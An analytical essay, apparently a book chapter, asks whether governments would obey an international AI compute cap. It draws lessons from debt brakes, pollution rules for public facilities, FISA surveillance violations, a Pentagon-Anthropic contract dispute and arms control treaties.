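If the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs and the economy is 2% smaller than its trend, it may spend 81.6 billion. In a boom it must spend less than it collects. Officials record any overspending in a separate account, and the government has to make up for it in later years. In an emergency, a majority of all members in each chamber of parliament can allow extra spending, but the government has to pay that back too. Federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to 97 billion in 2019. It rose again during the pandemic, and parliament gave the government until 2035 to make up for the emergency spending.

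In 2024 some Swiss politicians proposed a 15-billion-franc fund for the army and for Ukraine, outside the debt brake's normal limit. The upper house rejected it. Changing the debt brake itself would have required winning another referendum. *Do fiscal rules matter?* (Brändle and Elsener 2024), a survey by two economists at the Swiss finance ministry, also mentions the large popular majority behind the rule. But Switzerland started with moderate debts and a strong economy. It also felt less threatened by Russia in 2024 than Germany did, so the debt brake has not yet been tested by a serious fear of war.

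### Germany's debt brake and the army

Germany copied much of the Swiss model in 2009, when it put a debt brake into its constitution. *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget* (Uebelmesser, 2023) explains that the federal government could normally borrow only 0.35% of GDP a year, after adjusting for the business cycle. Parliament could suspend the limit in an emergency, and did so during the pandemic. By the end of 2021, the government had not needed €60 billion of the borrowing parliament had authorised. A new coalition moved this permission to borrow into a climate fund, to spend over the following years.

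According to Brussels Signal's *German government on the ropes after devastating budget ruling* (2023), the coalition also changed the accounting rules so that the whole €60 billion counted as borrowing in 2021, when the debt brake was suspended.

The main opposition group, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, challenged the transfer in court, with 197 of their members of parliament as applicants (Federal Constitutional Court, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, 2023). In November 2023 the court struck the transfer down, partly because parliament had passed the change in early 2022 instead of before the end of 2021. Waldhoff, in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, draws the wider lesson that a government may use emergency debt only for the emergency that justified it, and within a strict time limit. The government obeyed the ruling.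 A year later the coalition collapsed, partly because its members could not agree on suspending the brake again.

The Christian Democrats then won the election of February 2025. Their leader, Friedrich Merz, had defended the brake during the campaign, but within days of winning he was negotiating to loosen it, as Germans began to doubt that the United States would still defend Europe. Parties that might have blocked the change had won more than a third of the seats in the new parliament, so Merz put it to the outgoing parliament instead. The amendment needed two-thirds of both chambers and passed on 21 March, 17 days after the negotiating parties had announced it.

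Defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the borrowing limit set by Germany's debt brake. The exemption has no upper bound and also covers the intelligence services, civil protection, the security of computer systems, and aid to countries under attack. If Germany spent 3.5% of GDP on these purposes, it could borrow 2.5% of GDP outside the brake, seven times what the brake normally allows for everything else. The amendment that introduced the exemption also created a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure.

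In 2025, the EU also let member states ask to exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for four years if the money went on defence. The finance ministers granted this to fifteen countries in July and to Germany in October.

### What would a compute cap need to survive?

Germany's constitution set a clear numerical limit, the opposition was willing to sue, and the court was willing to rule against the government. This stopped the government from using pandemic money for climate policy, but it did not keep defence spending under the limit once two-thirds of parliament wanted to exempt it. The Swiss rule is better protected because parliament cannot amend it without the voters' approval. In Italy's towns and in the American states with effective rules, the people who could enforce the limit also did not owe their jobs to the politicians it restrained. The EU's ministers and the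 US Congress, by contrast, could excuse themselves from their own rules.

The pressure that defeated the German rule would act more directly on a compute cap. The debt brake restricted the army only because weapons cost money, whereas a cap would bar it from building certain kinds of weapons or intelligence tools. Ministers would be most tempted to exempt the army when they most feared a rival, which is also when the rival would most need to trust the cap. Exempting the army from the start, as today's AI laws do, would avoid a later breach but give rivals nothing to rely on.

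However, Germany received nothing from Russia in return for limiting its debt. Norland's ministers would have a reason to hesitate that Merz did not have, because if they abandoned a shared compute cap, their rivals would probably abandon it too. Merz also changed the rule openly. If Norland had to amend its constitution before its army could exceed the cap, other countries would learn of its plans in advance. The notice would have to be much longer than Germany's 17 days, because the army's cluster could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days, and rivals would need time to respond.

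If some military exemption is unavoidable, the EU's version is a better example to follow than Germany's. Norland could let its army train models up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for two years, instead of exempting it from the cap entirely. Inspectors could then still catch a breach. They would also have to check that the exemption was used only for military purposes, because governments can define "military" very broadly when money depends on it. In 2025, Italian ministers suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count towards NATO's target for defence spending.

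## Do governments obey regulators, courts and insiders at home?

Inspectors who policed a military exemption would be one part of the state regulating another, which is a common arrangement. Public hospitals, town waterworks and naval bases all have to follow pollution laws that another public body enforces, and researchers have measured how well they comply.

### Public and private polluters

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared American facilities that provide the same service under the same law but have different owners. For the Clean Air Act, they used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on the 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states enforce both laws. The estimates adjust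 for past violations, the state, the year, local poverty and other differences between facilities.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking any air rule | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: serious or persistent violation | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities: testing and reporting violations | 29% more |
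| Power plants and hospitals: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely (not significant) |
| Power plants and hospitals: a fine | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities: formal action after a violation | 3% less likely (not significant) |

Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones on all four measures. For air pollution, the gap was only about one percentage point, and it was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public facilities is weaker, since only the difference in fines was significant.

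They attribute both patterns to politics. A company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, whereas the manager of a public plant has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or bills. Penalties also work less well on public bodies. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the EPA can't credibly threaten to shut down the navy. Public bodies often have allies in the legislature too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got an exemption from Congress.

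The statistics do not test this explanation directly. Public facilities may also have harder jobs, because they often serve places that no private company wants to serve. Most of them also belong to local governments. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 were local and only 15 were federal. The study therefore mainly shows what happens when a higher government regulates a lower one, as with the Italian towns and their deficits. Norland's army would be harder to punish than a town's waterworks, because the army and the inspectors answer to the same ministers.

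Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act were public. Towns run most large sewage works, which accounts for part of that share. But Davies and Probst also describe the national government's own nuclear sites, run by the Energy Department, as the worst hazardous waste problem in the country.

### How the weapons plants escaped outside regulation

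The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, made America's nuclear weapons and set the safety rules for the plants that made them. From 1954 it also both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics thought these jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. Civilian reactors got an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants, which went to an agency that soon became part of the new Department of Energy, continued to regulate themselves.

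The public learned only in 1983 that hundreds of tonnes of mercury had escaped from a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Department of Energy claimed that the ordinary hazardous waste law did not apply to the plant, until a federal judge rejected the argument in 1984.

Even then, the EPA could not sue the Energy Department. The Justice Department held that one federal agency cannot sue another, because both answer to the president, who would in effect be suing himself. The EPA could negotiate, and prosecutors could charge contractors. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Its operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no one from the Energy Department.

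State governments do not answer to the president, so they could sue federal agencies, but federal immunity limited what they could win. Ohio wanted to fine the Energy Department for past pollution from its uranium plant at Fernald. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the department conceded that courts could fine it to enforce orders about its future conduct, but it claimed immunity from penalties for past violations, and the Court agreed. Ohio had asked for only $250,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), but the ruling meant that a federal site could pollute without risking a state fine until a judge ordered it to stop.

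Congress reversed the ruling for hazardous waste less than six months later, in the Federal Facility Compliance Act. According to EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table*, states can now sue federal agencies and collect fines, and the EPA must take administrative action against those agencies as it would against anyone else. The Energy Department got a three-year grace period for storing waste that is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. Under the statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Application of Federal, State, and local law to Federal facilities*, the protection continues after that for as long as the department keeps to an approved treatment plan.

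The department negotiated such plans with the states, and some of the penalties were large. After a drum of waste burst in an underground store in New Mexico in 2014, the state sought $54 million for violations there and at the Los Alamos laboratory. The department settled by agreeing to fund about $74 million worth of roads and other projects.

Taxpayers pay the fines imposed on a federal department, so Idaho's approach may be more useful for compute. Under a 1995 settlement, Idaho can stop the Department of Energy from bringing spent nuclear fuel to a national laboratory in the state if the department misses its clean-up deadlines. The department failed to treat its liquid waste by the end of 2012, so Idaho's attorney general kept out research fuel that the laboratory wanted. In 2019 the attorney general agreed to let in a small amount once the treatment plant was working, and the plant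 started treating waste in 2023. Idaho could not make the engineers work faster, but it blocked the fuel for years and the department accepted this.

The 1992 reform also left gaps. The department still regulates radiation safety at most of its own sites, and the independent board that Congress set up to watch the weapons plants can only make recommendations. The president can exempt a federal site from the waste law if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest". In 1994 workers from the secret air base at Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over toxic waste they said contractors had burned in open pits. President Clinton exempted the base from any disclosure under the waste law that would reveal classified information, and the courts dismissed the workers' case because hearing it would have exposed state secrets. Later presidents kept renewing the exemption.

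A classified data centre would be more like Groom Lake than Fernald. Ohio's officials could at least test the water outside Fernald's fence, but a forbidden training run would not pollute any water for outsiders to test.

### A court for secret programmes

Government surveillance is the closest match to a secret AI project. Both use computers in secret, and the people in charge believe the country's safety depends on the work. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated American intelligence agencies. It found that for 30 years the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors had received, without warrants, copies of international telegrams from three cable companies. By the end, analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters.

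In 1978 Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required warrants from a special court for wiretaps on suspected foreign agents inside the country. The Chief Justice chooses the court's members from ordinary federal judges, whom the president cannot dismiss. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Government lawyers secretly advised him that this was legal. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. In 2008 Congress legalised much of it and shielded the telephone companies from lawsuits. Under the new law, the court approved general rules instead of individual targets.

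Agencies often broke the court's rules in the programmes that did go before it. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the NSA had been checking new telephone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major programme. In 2022 Judge Rudolph Contreras reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of intelligence databases. The FBI had looked up protesters, crime victims and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

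Searches fell sharply after the FBI made its staff opt in to searching this data and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. Official figures show about 3 million searches for Americans' details in the year to November 2021 and about 119,000 in the next. This comparison overstates the reforms' effect, because a single investigation of foreign hackers accounted for almost 2 million of the earlier searches. Even without those, the total fell by almost 90%.

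The judges learned of most of these failures because government lawyers found and reported them. A court that supervised military compute would depend on the same honesty, but its job would be easier in one respect. Checking whether the army has exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP mostly requires reliable records from its chips, whereas checking the FBI's searches for people's names, of which there may be thousands a day, requires a legal judgement about whether the agent had a good reason for each one. But if the army trained its model at a site the judges had never heard of, they would know no more about it than they knew about Bush's wiretaps in 2002.

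### What happens when officials defy a judge?

American judges rely on marshals who work for the Justice Department to carry out their orders, and the president can pardon anyone convicted of criminal contempt. In 2018, the law professor Nicholas Parrillo studied decades of contempt cases against federal agencies and found that higher courts almost always overturned fines and jail terms for officials. He thought that findings of contempt still worked because they shamed officials and their lawyers. His explanation is close to the view that political opinion, rather than law, restrains presidents.

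The second Trump administration has tested that shame. *The Washington Post* counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration by July 2025. In 57 of them, officials faced accusations of defying or frustrating the court. In the best-known case, Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan migrants. The planes went on to El Salvador, and appeals judges repeatedly halted his contempt inquiry.

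The most detailed count of cases in which the government defied court orders covers habeas corpus cases, in which a prisoner asks a judge to rule on whether the detention is lawful. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, listed 300 such immigration cases by 3 April. About a week later, Lawfare, the legal publication that runs their database, had raised the figure to 355. In *The Situation* (2026), Pompilio and Wittes wrote that they had undoubtedly missed others.

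Counts of violations don't show how often officials disobey, and Lawfare's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* acknowledges that much about the rate remains unknown. A rough rate is available for New Jersey, where a judge made the Justice Department check its own record. The department admitted to more than 50 violations in 547 cases over about two months, or roughly one for every ten cases. In Minnesota, the chief federal judge listed 96 orders that the immigration agency had violated in 74 cases, most of them in January 2026.

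Many of these violations were late releases, missed deadlines, or transfers to another state after a judge had forbidden them. Some probably resulted from overwork, since the government was detaining people faster than its lawyers could answer the petitions, and in New Jersey it seems to have obeyed most orders. The figures therefore do not show that the executive ignores courts whenever it likes. But these orders were easy to check, because each case had a prisoner who knew whether the government had complied and a lawyer who could complain the same day. If judges struggle to get prompt obedience in such cases, an order to stop a classified training run would be much harder to enforce.

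### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also depend on companies, which can refuse to help. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened when the government and Anthropic disagreed about the terms.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The terms did not worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

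That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security instead of a threat to it.

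Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that Congress had written to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. The next day, one of his under-secretaries emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

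Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which disagreed.

| 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | District court, California | Temporarily blocked the government-wide ban |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled the ban and the other designation unlawful |
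| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote. The Washington judges deferred more to the Pentagon. In April they had weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk.

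Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. An appeal in the California case was still pending in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). For now, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts but can sell to other agencies.

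Supporters of the Pentagon think a company should not set limits on an elected government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a firm may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces rely on. There is a good democratic argument for this view. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and most people might hate the next company's restrictions.

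That argument justifies buying from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but not telling every military contractor to shun the company. Officials also hardly acted as if they feared sabotage. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that by May the administration was looking for ways to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, against cyberattacks.

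Others see the dispute as proof that a private refusal can achieve little. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping its products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Pentagon had a replacement almost at once. It had lost only one supplier among several, much as a king refused by one banker could borrow from another. Still, Anthropic did not give in, and its valuation rose during the dispute. Its refusal also made the Pentagon's demands public, which a quiet agreement would not have done.

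Both sides have a point, and both arguments suggest that limits on compute should be in a law rather than in a supplier's terms of service. If Norland's parliament applied the cap to the army, a training run above the cap would be unlawful, so a cloud company could refuse to host it even under a contract for "all lawful uses". But the government would probably claim the right to decide what was lawful, and its lawyers might decide in secret, as Bush's did about his wiretaps.

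The dispute is also a warning to suppliers that can disable what they sell. The Pentagon's main complaint, according to Axios, was that Anthropic might "pull the plug" for ideological reasons. Judge Lin found no evidence that it could. A chipmaker whose products needed a new licence key every fortnight could do so, which would make it easier for a government to call the firm a security risk and buy from a rival. In July a defence bill in Congress contained a ban on designating domestic companies for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a ban would protect companies that refuse, but the army could still replace them.

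### Who inside the state could expose a forbidden run?

Employees of the army or its contractors may know about a forbidden run long before any judge does. Suppose each person who knows has the same small chance *q* of leaking, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 63%. With 30 people, it is 14%. AI systems that take over more of the research could therefore speed up the project and also make it less likely to leak, because fewer people would need to know about it.

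Leaks also tend to come late. The telegram programme lasted 30 years. Bush's wiretaps stayed out of the newspapers for four years, although a Justice Department lawyer had called a reporter in 2004. The NSA had been collecting Americans' telephone records under court orders for seven years when Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the practice in 2013. Norland's army needs 90 days, and the chance of a leak in that time is about 22% if 200 people each leak at the same yearly rate.

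Whistleblowers would be more useful during the preparations for training a model than during the training itself, because ordering chips and building a data centre takes much longer. They would also need a safe way to report. American intelligence staff can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to Congress. In 2019 the acting intelligence director withheld one such complaint, about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, from Congress for weeks, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Trump later dismissed the inspector general. A compute law could let staff report directly to a parliamentary committee that included the opposition, and require the committee to tell the inspectors.

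Parliament can also refuse funding. A budget ban works best before the army has bought its chips, because using them afterwards is cheap. Norland's 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, so running them for 90 days would use 54,000 megawatt-hours. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $4.3 million, which could easily go unnoticed in a defence budget. Even a large programme can partly survive a ban. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism, but parts of it continued under other names in the classified budget.

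A legislature's control of the budget is weaker still when it wants the government to do something. It could vote money for inspectors, and the president could decline to spend it. A 1974 American law forbids presidents to withhold funds without following set procedures, but it is hard to enforce. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the appeals court in Washington initially ruled in a 2025 dispute over foreign aid that the head of Congress's audit office was the proper person to enforce the law. The Supreme Court then let the administration withhold $4 billion, and said the 1974 law probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit.

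American state governments have an advantage over these insiders, because the president cannot dismiss a governor or cut off an attorney general's salary. A state that regulates electricity companies would also probably notice a new customer drawing 25 megawatts, unless the army generated its own power. But states cannot regulate a federal data centre unless Congress allows it, so Congress would have to pass a version of the 1992 Act for a compute cap, giving states the right to inspect as well as to fine. Its exemption would also have to be narrower than the one that kept Groom Lake secret.

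Even then, state inspectors would need security clearances, which the federal government grants and can refuse. Idaho's settlement suggests a way around this. The law could bar new chips from a federal data centre whenever state inspectors could not get in. The army would then have to give up new chips to keep inspectors out. It could still use the chips it already had, so inspections would have to begin before the first delivery.

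## Has arms control bound the states that police it?

Several arms control treaties have relied on inspectors from rival countries, whom the inspected government cannot dismiss. But the states that write these treaties usually have the most weapons, and they have often exempted themselves from the inspections they demand of others.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no military exemption. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised, like every other member, not to develop or stockpile germs as weapons. But the convention gave no one the right to carry out inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

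The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials soon suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the army's responsibility only in 1992.

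Biopreparat alone employed about 30,000 people. If each had a 0.5% chance of leaking each year, as in the earlier example of a secret AI project, the West would have heard from about three a week. But it had no detailed account from a senior insider until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. A compute cap that relied on whistleblowers would therefore restrain a democracy much more than a police state.

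As far as anyone knows, the United States kept its promise under the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had given up little. President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets.

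### Inspectors whom a president can turn away

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent international inspectorate in The Hague. Under its supervision, the United States eliminated a whole class of its own weapons, destroying the last of its declared stockpile of roughly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023. It finished eleven years after the final deadline, mainly because of technical problems and local opposition to burning the chemicals.

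Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the convention does not let the other member refuse. But the American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. When the Senate approved the convention, it also insisted that inspectors' samples not leave the country for analysis.

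No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the president's power remains untested. In September 2017 the inspectorate certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The British government asked the inspectorate to identify the poison, but not to search Russian laboratories.

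The inspectorate has also come under pressure. In 2002 its first director, José Bustani, was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was considering war. The American government accused him of mismanagement and called a special meeting, which dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then the inspectorate had a new director.

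### Inspections for everybody else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 explicitly treats its strongest members differently. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five have volunteered only some of their civilian sites for inspection. The American offer excludes anything of direct importance to national security, and the agency, which has little money to spare for countries that already have the bomb, inspects very few of the eligible sites.

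In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American alliances, which gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for a bomb. But the treaty commits the five nuclear states it recognises only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and Russia have scrapped most of their Cold War warheads, mainly under separate agreements or by their own choice, while China is building more.

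Governments have even set aside their promise to keep enforcing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it was inconvenient. India never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States responded by organising the main nuclear exporters into a group to restrict such trade. In 2008 it persuaded the same group to exempt India, which it now wanted as a partner against China.

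A compute treaty of this kind would let the leading AI powers keep their large clusters and inspect everyone else's. It might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would not limit a race between the leading powers.

### How the strong leave

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 anyway and restored American sanctions. He needed nobody's consent, because President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. The European governments objected, but their companies left Iran to avoid losing access to American banks. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the purity needed for a bomb.

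The Iran deal set up detailed inspections of Iran and sanctions if Iran broke the terms, but no comparable penalty if the United States did. Iran could retaliate only by restarting the nuclear work the deal was meant to stop.

New START was more equal. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each country inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but the United States could no longer check this on site. The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

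Most arms treaties let a member withdraw after a notice period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly covered members who wanted to leave early.

Finke suggests four months' notice for a compute cap. If a country outside the agreement had bought enough chips to catch up and was starting to build a data centre for them, members would have time to respond, because the fastest such construction so far took about four months. But Norland's army already has its chips and its building, so it would need only about 15 days to exceed the cap. Finke concedes that without some technical means of stopping each other, great powers would keep such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

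### Inspections that reveal too much

Ukrainian drones struck a Russian base for nuclear bombers in December 2022. When Putin later suspended New START, one reason he gave was that it would be absurd to let Americans inspect such bases while, as he claimed, the West was helping Ukraine attack them. He may also have had other motives.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this kind of fear is the main reason arms control is so uncommon. Inspections, they write, must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they help an enemy attack it. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's officials obstructed UN inspectors partly because they suspected that the inspections would help the United States find and kill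 him. The suspicion was partly justified, since American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his security services.

The earlier formula for when obeying pays can show how the trade-off works. As before, *g* is the gain from a breach, *δ* the weight on next year, *ℓ* the yearly loss from retaliation and *p* the chance of detection. Suppose that inspectors can raise *p* only by seeing more. Let *w* be what the agreement is worth to the inspected state and *s* the harm it would suffer if inspectors saw everything, and assume that the harm grows in proportion to *p*. The agreement can then work only if some value of *p* satisfies

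g(1 − δ) / (δℓ) ≤ p ≤ w/s

The left side is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and the right side is the highest that the state will tolerate. With *δ* = 0.9, *ℓ* = 10 and *g* = 45, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of catching a breach. If *w* is 10 and *s* is 15, the state will accept up to 67%, so a deal is possible. If better AI raises *g* to 70, inspectors need at least 78%, which is more than the state will accept, so no deal is possible.

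An army's data centre is difficult to inspect because the same chips might be used both to break codes and to plan air strikes. A list of every large cluster would also be a list of targets. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argues that arms control is hardest for technologies that armies and companies use widely and whose civilian and military versions look alike. AI fits that description better than missiles do. Methods that confirm how much computation a chip has done without revealing what it computed would reduce *s* and so make more inspection tolerable.

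### Would they have done it anyway?

States obey most of the treaties they sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this may be because governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they already planned to do. If so, high compliance is not evidence that a treaty could restrain a government that wanted to break it. A treaty that demanded a real sacrifice would need much stronger enforcement.

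Suppose Norland's army plans to train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Norland agrees to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors will find that it complies, even though the cap did not change the army's plans.

Several of the successes above look weaker in this light. Nixon gave up germ weapons before the treaty banning them existed. Congress ordered the army to destroy its ageing chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. But the same Congress was also paying for new ones to replace them, and the United States gave those up too as it negotiated the convention. So the convention did change American policy, but it can't be credited with the destruction of all 28,000 tonnes.

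The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is stronger evidence that arms control can bind the states that police it. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, many of them new, and each kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other's territory for 13 years. Neither side would have scrapped new missiles alone. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to end the arms race, and the treaty did not last under leaders with other aims. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

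Treaties may still be useful despite this objection, but a government's signature on a compute cap is poor evidence that the cap will bind it unless the cap forbids something its army wants. An agreement might begin with limits that require little sacrifice, but its members should not treat compliance with them as proof that tighter limits would hold.

### The plan to share out the atom

American officials faced a similar problem in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked a group of advisers how to control the bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer developed many of its ideas.

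The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected the idea of a treaty that only banned bombs and relied on inspectors to enforce the ban. If countries owned uranium mines and plutonium plants, each would suspect the others of diverting material, and inspectors would have to detect hidden intentions in ordinary industrial work. The report proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

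That left the danger that a country would seize the authority's plants on its own soil. The report therefore recommended spreading the plants around the world. Suppose five powers each hosted a fifth of the capacity. If one seized its share, everyone would know at once, and the other four could respond with four times the capacity. The seizing country would still have to make its bombs, so it would get no lasting lead. The plan relied only on each country seeing that a seizure would restart a race in which it had no advantage, rather than on anyone's good intentions.

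This reasoning only partly applies to chips. If five countries each hosted a cluster of 20,000 H100s under international control, a seizure would be as obvious as it would have been in 1946. But the seizing country could finish training a forbidden model within weeks, before the others had agreed on a response. The arrangement would deter a seizure if the other countries could quickly train an equally good model, but not if the first such model gave its owner a decisive advantage. Spreading chips across countries also doesn't protect a finished model from thieves, who can copy it without seizing the building.

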